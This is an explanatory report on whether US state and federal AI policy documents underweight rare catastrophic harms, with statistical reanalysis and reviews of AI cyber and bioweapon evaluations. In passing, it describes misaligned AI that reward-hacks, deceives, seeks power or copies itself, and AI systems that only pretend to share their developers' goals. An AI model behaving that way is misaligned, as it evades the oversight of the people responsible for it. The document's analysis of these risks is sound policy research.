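# Why rare but catastrophic AI harms may be underweighted in policy documents

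## What counts as a rare, severe AI harm, and what policy documents are

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares US state committee reports with research documents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm involving artificial intelligence (AI) come up in 57% of the research documents but only about 16% of the committee reports. The paper describes these harms as unlikely but very serious, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid or a biological weapon designed with the help of an AI model. The difference in coverage raises the question of whether the people who write AI policy give such events too little weight. The answer depends on what "weight" means and on what each kind of document is for.

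### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Most definitions of risk have two parts. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, take a similar definition from the Institute of Risk Management and place AI risks on a grid of likelihood against impact. They rate human extinction caused by a runaway AI system as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in potential impact. They offer these placements only as an illustration, and a proper assessment could move any of them.

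A rare catastrophe is an event that people judge unlikely in any one year but that would cause very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Researchers set different thresholds for "catastrophic." *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-point severity scale whose top level, catastrophic, starts at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. An attack that killed 50,000 people would be a rare catastrophe as defined here, but it would rank one level below catastrophic on the survey's scale and fall far short of Chin's example. An estimate of how likely a "catastrophe" is therefore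 has little meaning unless its threshold is given. "Rare" is also a judgment rather than a measured frequency, and the surveyed experts rated some of these harms as much more likely than the word suggests.

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm if it happens. Suppose that AI-enabled fraud costs a state $50 million every year, and that an AI-enabled attack on its infrastructure has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss from the attack is $100 million a year, twice the loss from fraud. Yet there is a 99% chance that a decade will pass without such an attack, so an official who relies on experience will probably see only the fraud. The comparison also depends heavily on the estimated probability of an attack. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from the attack falls to $10 million a year,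 a fifth of the loss from fraud. It is very hard to tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

### How the AI Risk Repository sorts AI harms

Researchers need a common list of risks to compare what different groups write about. Migineishvili and colleagues used the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built the first version, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), by searching for existing classifications of AI risk and asking experts to suggest more. They extracted 777 risks from 43 documents, with quotations and page numbers. They then sorted the risks into the existing classification that fitted best, changing its categories wherever a risk did not fit. A separate scheme in the database sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether anyone intends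 it, and whether it arises before or after the system goes into use.

The first version had 7 domains and 23 categories, which the researchers call subdomains. An April 2025 update added a 24th category, for risks from interactions between several AI systems, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions up to December 2025, when the database passed 1,700 risks. The database now draws on 74 documents, but Migineishvili and colleagues used an earlier version that drew on 65. The table shortens the current list on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page.

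| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
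| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

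Even documents written to classify AI risks leave out most of these categories. In the first version, documents covered 7 of the 23 categories on average, and the most thorough covered 16. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 54% of the documents but made up 5% of the individual risks, so the percentage of documents that mention a subject doesn't show how much they write about it. An even split across the 23 categories would give each about 4% of the risks.

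### Weapons, dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals

The cyber, weapons and mass harm category covers people who use AI to build cyber weapons, develop or improve other weapons, or cause mass harm with weapons. It includes lethal autonomous weapons and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Slattery and colleagues cite a small pharmaceutical company that used generative AI in 2022 to design 40,000 chemical nerve agents in less than six hours. They also describe attackers who use AI to find weak points in a national power grid, or to work out where to release a biological agent so that it spreads furthest.

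The category includes more than rare catastrophes. It also covers a criminal who uses a coding assistant to write slightly cheaper malware and an army that fields autonomous drones, though neither case has to be rare or kill many people. A committee that warns only about AI-written malware has therefore mentioned the category without considering a catastrophe.

Some catastrophic harms also belong elsewhere in the Repository. The dangerous capabilities category covers AI systems with abilities that raise their potential for mass harm, such as deception, weapons design, cyber-offense and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves). Saeri and colleagues place a harm under cyberattacks and weapons if it requires a human to wield AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. In Chin's account of how a CBRN attack unfolds,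 the hazard is an AI model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense, and it may never lead to harm, because the same biological knowledge can serve medical research. Saeri and colleagues concede that the overlap between the categories is still large in practice, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

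The other related harm comes from AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, including those of its designers or users. Researchers call this misalignment. It requires no attacker, unlike misuse, in which people use AI to do damage. Misalignment can arise in training through reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, or through goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces unwanted behavior in new situations. The results range from trivial to catastrophic. In the worst cases, a system might deceive people, seek power or copy itself, and counts that cover only cyberattacks and weapons miss these cases.

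### What each kind of policy document is for

State legislatures and governors often lack technical expertise in AI, so they set up study committees, task forces and working groups to examine it and recommend what to do. Migineishvili and colleagues found such bodies in 31 states, and found published reports from 18 of them. The reports are 5 to 100 pages long and are not binding. They are useful to researchers because they record concerns and disagreements that a finished bill leaves out. A harm may be missing from a report because the members overlooked it, dismissed it, or were assigned a different topic, as in Indiana, where the task force studied how state agencies use AI.

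A bill is a proposed law, and a statute is a law that a legislature has enacted. Many deal with a single subject, so the drafters of a bill on AI in hiring have no reason to mention nerve agents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a study of 684 federal documents, gives this narrow focus as one reason why low percentages are normal. The documents came from AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of laws, bills, orders and standards that directly address AI. AGORA deliberately excludes general laws, including securities regulation, civil rights law and common-law tort doctrines, according to the *Documentation* published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the Georgetown group that runs the archive. A harm may therefore be missing from AI statutes because an older law already covers it. A harm that is mentioned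 may also not be covered by any enacted law, because the study counted proposed and enacted documents alike and many proposals never become law.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies of the executive branch. It reflects the priorities of one administration, and the next can undo it. President Biden's 2023 order directed federal agencies to oversee AI development, and the Trump administration began to dismantle that policy after the 2024 election. A harm's absence from an order may therefore reflect only what one administration wanted its agencies to work on.

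Standards set out methods or requirements that organizations can follow, often by choice. The best-known American example for AI is the voluntary Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chin points out that it describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems rather than prescribing specific types of risk. A company that follows it might still identify a weapons risk in its product, but the framework does not require it to look for one. The content of a standard can also influence government policy. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), the 2023 executive order was partly based on NIST's framework, which also inspired many state proposals.

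In company safety frameworks, developers set out how they will test and restrict their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Chin finds that these frameworks generally include tests for particular capabilities, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior among the areas of consensus. Omitting biological weapons from such a framework would be a serious gap, but few readers would be surprised if it omitted bias in hiring. Expectations are nearly reversed for a committee studying how a state government should use AI.

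Hung and colleagues distinguish mentioning a risk from planning for it. Breadth of coverage is the share of documents that mention the risk. Depth is the share of those documents that set out detailed measures against it, typically in at least a paragraph and with clear procedures. A long bill with only one sentence about bioweapons therefore raises breadth and lowers depth.

### Three meanings of "underweighted"

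In its weakest sense, "underweighted" means that policy writers mention a harm less often than researchers do, as in the gap between 57% and 16%. This gap doesn't show that the researchers' percentage is the right one. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the committee reports with documents that other researchers had selected because they classify AI risks, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison asymmetric. Anyone who compiles a list of AI risks has good reason to include every serious one, while a committee has to choose what to recommend to its own state.

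A stronger claim is that a harm gets less weight than its expected loss warrants. Sætra and Danaher cite a principle of proportionality, under which the effort put into managing a risk should reflect the level of that risk. Showing that a government falls short of this would require estimates of probability and severity, and a measure of effort such as money, staff or legal duties. Mentions of a risk in policy documents are a poor measure of effort, because an organization can acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it, which is one of the four standard responses Sætra and Danaher list. An agency can also work against a danger that no AI committee has written about.

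For someone deciding what to do next, the most useful comparison is between the weight a harm gets and the amount of harm that policy could prevent. In the earlier example of the state with the fraud and infrastructure problems, suppose the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. A given budget would halve the fraud, saving $25 million a year, but would cut the chance of the attack by only a tenth, saving $10 million a year in expected loss. The attack has the larger expected loss, but spending the money on fraud would prevent more harm. If the same budget could halve the chance of the attack, it would save $50 million a year, and spending it on the attack would prevent more harm. Saeri and colleagues collected some evidence on preventable harm by asking experts to rate each risk twice, once assuming that governments and organizations add no new AI-specific measures and once assuming that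 they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The difference between the ratings is only a rough guide, because the researchers described those efforts so briefly that each expert may have pictured a different set of policies.

Document counts can show only whether policy writers mention a harm less often than researchers do. They don't measure probabilities, budgets or the effects of a policy. Hung and colleagues say they measure "documentary attention" and warn that a low count does not show that a risk lacks adequate governance. Equal percentages would not show that the weight is right, either. Three of the 18 state reports, or about 16%, mentioned bioweapons. If seven more committees had each added one sentence about them, the share would have risen to 10 of 18, or 56%, nearly matching the research documents without changing the protection against bioweapons.

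## What counts of policy documents show

Researchers have counted how often AI harms come up in state committee reports, in federal documents, and in a mixed set of laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies. State committee reports rarely mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, while federal documents mention them more often than discrimination. Neither gives much space to harm from AI systems that pursue their own goals.

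### State committee reports

Migineishvili and colleagues looked for committees by running up to 64 Google searches for each state and checking the first ten results of each. They recorded the risks mentioned in each of the 18 published reports and matched them to the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository. A sentence counted only if it presented something as a risk, challenge or concern. For example, a warning that people's data could leak counted, but a statement that data privacy is important did not. One mention was enough, however brief, and a single sentence could count toward several categories. The researchers compared the results with the 65 research documents that Slattery and colleagues had collected by March 2025.

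The two largest gaps between the research documents and the committee reports both involve potential catastrophes. AI pursuing its own goals comes up in 48% of the research documents and none of the committee reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm come up in 57% of the research documents and 16% of the committee reports. The gap is smaller for dangerous capabilities, which come up in 25% and 11% respectively.

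Committees wrote about some kinds of AI misuse about as often as researchers did. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation appear in 44% of the reports and 40% of the research documents, while disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale appear in 50% and 51%. Cyberattacks and weapons belong to the same domain of the Repository, but committees seldom wrote about them. The gap therefore isn't due to a general lack of interest in malicious actors.

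Some subjects come up in a larger share of the committee reports than of the research documents. Half of the reports mention that AI performs worse for some groups of people than for others, compared with 17% of the research documents. Half mention a lack of transparency, compared with 33%.

Risks were not the main subject of many reports, however. Migineishvili and colleagues separately scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in each of nine areas. For government services, the reports together earned 30 of 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. They mentioned no risks for agriculture.

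### How strong the state result is

The paper puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 16% in its table but 13% in its text. Only the table can be right, because two of 18 reports is 11.1% and three is 16.7%, so no number of reports gives 13%. The paper contains other slips. For example, it attributes several recommendations to Alaska, although its map shows that Alaska had no committee. The recommendations probably came from Arkansas, which the paper abbreviates as "AK."

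Migineishvili and colleagues checked whether the differences could be due to chance with a chi-squared test, which measures how far two sets of counts depart from a shared pattern. The statistic was 40.04, with a p-value of 0.015. If committees and researchers spread their mentions across the categories in the same way, differences this large would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

That result applies to all 24 categories together. Rebuilding the counts from the published percentages gives a chi-squared value of about 39.5, close to the reported one. Only about 6% of that value comes from cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with about 28% from unequal performance across groups, which committees mention more often than researchers do, and 15% from AI pursuing its own goals. The test also assumes that mentions are independent, although a single document can contain a dozen of them.

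The researchers then used standardized residuals to find the categories that stood out. A residual is roughly the number of standard deviations between the actual count and the expected one. They flagged any category with a residual of at least 1.28 in either direction and described this as 90% confidence. When a difference can go either way, however, a cutoff of 1.28 gives only 80% confidence, and 90% requires 1.645. With 24 categories, four or five would pass the lower cutoff by chance, and five did. In the rebuilt table, the category covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm has a residual of about −1.4, which passes only the lower cutoff. The category for AI pursuing its own goals has a residual of about −2.3, which passes both.

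Fisher's exact test is better suited to a single category with so few reports, because it calculates the probability of each possible split of the mentions between the two groups. Migineishvili and colleagues do not report this test, but it gives a p-value of about 0.003 when comparing 3 of 18 reports with 37 of 65 research documents. (The published percentages fit a total of 63 research documents better than 65, but using 36 of 63 barely changes the p-value.) This would be strong evidence of a real difference if someone had set out to study only this category.

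But the researchers compared 24 categories, and with that many comparisons, a few large gaps are likely to appear by chance. A common correction divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.002. The gap on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm narrowly misses this threshold. The gap on AI pursuing its own goals (0 of 18 against 31 of 65) easily meets it, with a p-value of about 0.00007. The gap on dangerous capabilities (2 of 18 against about 16 of 65) has a p-value of about 0.34, so chance could easily explain it.

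The correction is strict, and narrowly missing its threshold doesn't mean the gap is an accident. A bigger concern is that the result depends heavily on a few judgments. One researcher matched the risks to the categories, consulting colleagues as needed. If that person had found one more report with a sentence about AI-written malware, the count would have risen to 4 of 18 and the p-value to about 0.016. The 18 reports are all the team could find, not a random sample of a larger group, so the p-values can only suggest whether other committees would show the same pattern.

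Part of the gap exists because committees list fewer risks overall. The average report mentions about 6 of the 24 categories, and the average research document about 8.5. If committees had mentioned every category less often in that proportion, about 41% of the reports, or 7 of 18, would have mentioned the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but only 3 did. Shorter lists therefore account for about 16 of the gap's 40 percentage points, and the other 24 are specific to this category.

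The choice of documents could also explain part of the gap on weapons, since research documents that set out to list AI risks will naturally mention more of them. But it can't easily explain all of it, because the same effect should raise the research documents' figures for fraud and disinformation, and the committees' figures match them on both. Research papers that advise governments would make a fairer comparison, since their writers also have to decide what to leave out.

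The reports are also getting old. Vermont's is from 2020, and most of the others are from 2023 to 2025. The researchers stopped searching a state once they found one committee, so they could have missed a second body with a different assignment. The count is good evidence of what the first wave of state committees wrote, but much weaker evidence of what state officials think in late 2026.

### Federal documents

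Hung and colleagues studied 684 proposed and enacted federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They used scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had classified each document by whether it left out a risk, mentioned it briefly or set out detailed measures against it.

Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 112 of the federal documents, or 16.4%. That is almost the same percentage as in the state reports, but it is fairly high for federal documents, which mention fewer than four categories of risk on average. Unfair discrimination, the most common risk in both the state reports and the research documents, appears in only 87 federal documents. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123. AI pursuing its own goals appears in just 38, or 5.6%.

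Federal documents also cover cyberattacks and weapons in unusual detail. Of the 112 documents that mention them, 48 (43%) set out detailed measures, the third-highest share of any category, just behind toxic content and lack of transparency. Security weaknesses in AI systems appear in 332 documents, more than any other risk, but only 22% of those give detailed measures. Of the 38 documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 10 give detailed measures.

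The federal figures are uncertain, however, because the paper's appendix appears to swap the definitions of two categories. The definition printed under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" covers cyber weapons, nerve agents and mass harm, while the one under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers scams, blackmail and plagiarism. If the definitions were only misplaced in the appendix, the count for cyberattacks and weapons is 112. If the language model used the definitions as printed, the count is 160, or 23.4% of the documents, and 62 of those give detailed measures.

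Hung and colleagues report one result that fits the higher count. Only 20% of the documents in their fraud category mention finance and insurance, even though the experts they drew on rated that sector extremely vulnerable to fraud. A figure that low would make more sense if the documents were about weapons rather than fraud. This is only a hint, since a bill on deepfakes or election scams might also leave out banks. Either way, cyberattacks and weapons come up more often than discrimination.

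Much of this attention probably comes from defense policy. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of them came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set military policy. Of the 684 documents that Hung and colleagues studied, 415 mention national security, and 282 of them discuss it in detail.

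The federal count is harder to interpret because the category includes the military's own autonomous weapons, which Hung and colleagues do not count separately. The totals of 112 or 160 documents could therefore overstate how often federal policy deals with catastrophic misuse. On the other hand, Hung and colleagues point out that some national security documents may be classified and so missing from the archive.

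The count also gives every document the same weight. One section of a flood-forecasting act, which sets up hydrology research fellowships and suggests AI as a possible topic, counts as much as a major executive order. A few broad orders on weapons risks could matter more than dozens of minor provisions, or many minor provisions could make federal policy look more active than it is.

### How far to trust machine coding

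The federal study uses scores from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's governance map, in which a language model classifies the documents in the AGORA archive. The map began as a joint pilot with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The pilot team compared five language models with six human reviewers, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. An April 2026 update, announced as the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), raised the total to more than 1,000.

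The comparison with human reviewers covered only six documents. If those were typical of the federal set, one or two would mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which is far too few to show how often the model misses such a mention or finds one that isn't there. The map's developers use spot checks to correct errors, and a systematic validation study is under way.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has already found some biases in the model's scores. It warns that the model tends to score a document as covering a risk when the document only contains language about governance, and it advises readers to use the scores as a guide to broad patterns. On an earlier page, the *AI Governance Map*, the Initiative says the model did not interpret "governance failure" accurately enough for that result to be usable. Governance failure is nevertheless the second most common risk in the federal study,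 with 267 documents.

If the model too readily marks documents as covering a topic, fewer documents discuss cyberattacks and weapons than reported. The same bias would probably raise the counts for other categories too, so a category's rank is more reliable than its percentage. A person produced the 16% figure for state reports, while a language model with a known tendency to overcount produced the 16% figure for federal documents, so the two figures are not the same kind of measurement.

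Many of the documents have no legal force, either. The map classifies most of the archive as "hard law," meaning obligations that a court or agency could enforce. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 43% of the documents in that group are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are proposals.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's map also shows which stages of an AI system's life the documents address, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. Risks specific to frontier AI tended to be underrepresented or to appear at only a few stages. This fits with the low federal count for AI pursuing its own goals, but is harder to reconcile with the relatively high count for dangerous capabilities.

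### Laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies

A researcher can choose the most important documents and score each one closely, instead of counting every document equally. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 documents, including the EU AI Act, NIST's Risk Management Framework and the safety policies of leading AI companies, on 29 types of risk in eight groups. A score of 0 means the document doesn't address the risk, 1 that it only mentions it, 2 that it contains specific provisions, and 3 that it backs those provisions with enforcement such as audits or penalties.

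The average score was 0.64, below the level of a bare mention. When Franklin averaged the scores within each of the eight groups, 58% of the results amounted to no coverage and 30% to a mention without working provisions. Only 2% reached the level of provisions with enforcement, and nearly all of those came from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

In these documents, the severe risks get more attention than many of the everyday ones. Alignment and control had the highest average score, at 1.04. Security and conflict averaged 0.73, and long-term and existential risks 0.67. Human and societal risks averaged 0.35, and economic risks such as job loss 0.30. This pattern is close to the opposite of what Migineishvili and colleagues found in the state reports.

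Company policies account for some of this difference. The safety frameworks of Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy) and Google DeepMind each scored 2.3 on both alignment and security. The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and 0.5 on security, even though it is binding and the company policies are voluntary. Both company frameworks scored 0.3 or less on economic risks.

There are reasons for some caution about these scores. Franklin picked the documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which favors the risks that frontier developers worry about. The scores also come from a single author, although Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind them so that others can check. Eleven types of risk had almost no coverage in any of the 21 documents, including monitoring for AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals and plans for coordinating during a crisis.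 These risks are also severe, so the relatively high averages for alignment and security do not mean that coverage is complete.

### Researchers' concerns and recorded incidents

The comparisons with the Repository all use researchers' concerns as the benchmark. Another possible benchmark is the harm that AI has already caused. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares researchers' concerns with those of developers and with recorded incidents. The researchers' concerns came from an earlier version of the Repository with 967 risks. The developers' concerns were drawn from a collection of about 460,000 model cards, the pages that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The incidents were 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports of harm involving AI.

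Only 14% of the model cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were copies of one another. When developers wrote about risks, they mostly discussed bias and technical failures. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks they mentioned, compared with 17% of the risks researchers mentioned and 22% of recorded incidents. Judged by its share of incidents, malicious use got slightly too little attention from researchers and far too little from developers.

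However, nearly all of the 22% of incidents that involved misuse were either fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (15% of all incidents) or disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (7%). Almost none involved cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of all incidents.

The pattern in recorded incidents is very close to the one in the state reports, where fraud and disinformation are common, weapons are scarce and misaligned goals are absent. A committee that relied on those incidents would have listed much the same misuse risks. Reliance on incident data is therefore one possible explanation for the state result, and the similarity supports the view that committees were responding sensibly to the evidence they had.

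Incident records can't show that the committees were right to leave out the other risks, because a database that covers only a decade or so would probably not include a rare catastrophe. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about social and economic harms, which made up 18% of the risks researchers covered but only 4% of incidents. They regard researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking, because the harms develop slowly and are less likely to make the news.

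The incident data come from news reports, so they probably miss cyberattacks that victims or governments keep quiet, and they stop in January 2025. The language model GPT-4o sorted the incidents into categories. When the researchers tested it on risks that people had already classified, its choice of domain matched theirs 83% of the time, and many of the disagreements involved misuse. The percentages could therefore be off by several points, but weapons would still be an uncommon type of incident.

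### Comparing the levels of government

The table shows how often each risk comes up and where it ranks among the 24 categories. Ranks are easier to compare than percentages because the documents differ so much in length and purpose. Two of the federal entries include a second figure, which applies if Hung and colleagues swapped the results for weapons and fraud.

| Category | Research documents | State committee reports | Federal documents |
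|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% (3rd) | 16% (joint 13th) | 16% (10th) or 23% (7th) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% (6th) | 0% (joint last) | 6% (joint 17th) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% (19th) | 11% (joint 17th) | 18% (9th) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% (9th) | 44% (joint 5th) | 23% (7th) or 16% (10th) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% (5th) | 50% (joint 2nd) | 19% (8th) |
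| Unfair discrimination | 63% (1st) | 61% (1st) | 13% (12th) |

Another way to allow for the differences is to compare each category's share of all mentions. The category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm accounts for about 6.7% of mentions in the research documents and 2.8% in the state reports. In federal documents it accounts for 4.3%, or 6.1% if the higher count is correct. The state share is less than half the research share, while the federal share is either somewhat below the research share or nearly equal to it, depending on which count is correct.

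Dangerous capabilities receive about 3% of mentions in the research documents and 4.7% in federal documents, so federal policy writers gave them relatively more attention than researchers did. Federal writers gave relatively less attention to AI pursuing its own goals, which receives 5.6% of mentions in the research documents, 1.4% in federal documents and none in the state reports.

The evidence that American policy documents neglect AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks is therefore limited to the state committee reports, most of them written between 2023 and 2025. There are only 18 of these reports, and the result narrowly fails a strict statistical test. Federal documents mention these harms fairly often and in more detail than most other risks, though some of that attention may concern the military's own use of AI. The evidence of a gap is stronger for misaligned AI, which researchers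 discuss often but policy writers at both levels rarely mention.

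## How likely these harms are

Migineishvili and colleagues call cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm unlikely but don't estimate a probability for any of them. No single estimate could cover a category that includes both AI-written malware, which criminals already use, and engineered epidemics, which most forecasters consider very unlikely in any one year. State committees also left out loss of control over AI systems, and experts disagree sharply about how likely that is.

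### Cyberattacks that use AI

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and government-linked attackers already use AI to analyze known software flaws, write code for hacking tools and avoid detection. The report is a review by more than 100 independent experts of evidence published before December 2025. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. At that time, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

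It is harder to say how many attacks happen because of AI. Ransomware attacks on industrial organizations rose by 87% in a year, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates AI's contribution to data and password theft as limited and probably secondary to other causes, and its contribution to the growth in phishing as very likely. Most of the evidence comes from security companies and AI developers, who can rarely tell whether an attack would have failed without AI. Some of the apparent growth may also reflect better detection.

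The incident records that Rao and colleagues studied stop in January 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers use AI now. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 report that uses international incident records up to August 2026, describes criminal misuse of AI as growing rapidly, with strong evidence of both cyberattacks and fraud.

### Cyberattacks with catastrophic damage

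Most cyberattacks fall far short of a catastrophe. On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, an attack that cuts power to several cities is one level below catastrophic. A catastrophic attack would have to leave several countries without power, kill more than 1 million people or cause more than $100 billion in losses. There is no record of an AI-enabled attack on that scale, so the best evidence comes from tests of what AI models can do.

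The strongest public evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions of these tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

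The harder tests simulate an attack on a whole network. One of them, "The Last Ones," has 32 steps, and the testers estimate it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower," which focuses on computer systems that control physical equipment.

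The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon overcame that failure, completing "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The institute also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain because those models completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the test.

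Skeptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some of them point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber tests. In the AI Security Institute's testing, GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a reasonable argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it does little to show that a serious attack is unlikely, because a capability that several developers have is harder to keep away from attackers.

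The simulated networks were easy targets, which is the better reason for caution. The testers gave the models network access and told them to attack. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

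For a capable model to lead to a catastrophe, someone would also have to want that much damage, get access to the model, get past the defenses of important systems and keep those systems from recovering quickly. The tests show that one of these obstacles is shrinking fast, but they don't measure how likely the whole sequence is.

### Biological and chemical weapons

AI models now do very well on written tests of dangerous biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Scale Labs and its research partners found that novices with AI did better than trained experts on several computer-based biology tests, and consistently better than novices who had only internet search. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution because they could not rule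 out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, which written tests can't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of hands-on work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks, all the necessary materials and very little instruction, and asked them to do tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards.

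AI didn't produce a clear benefit. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences in the full sample.

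The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show how much newer models would help, or how much AI adds for people with laboratory training. The trial also supplied the participants' materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

More direct tests are difficult to run because they could break national security laws or weapons treaties. Researchers usually study harmless substitutes instead, and governments keep much of the relevant information classified. The public evidence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is mostly about biological ones, because chemical risks have been tested less and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not review radiological or nuclear weapons.

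At a meeting in London in April 2026, an international group of experts warned that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. Their warning is an informed judgment that the risk is growing, but it isn't an estimate of how large the risk is.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The researchers asked both groups for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then described 13 things that AI might become able to do and asked how each would change the answer.

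The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The generalists' answers were similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

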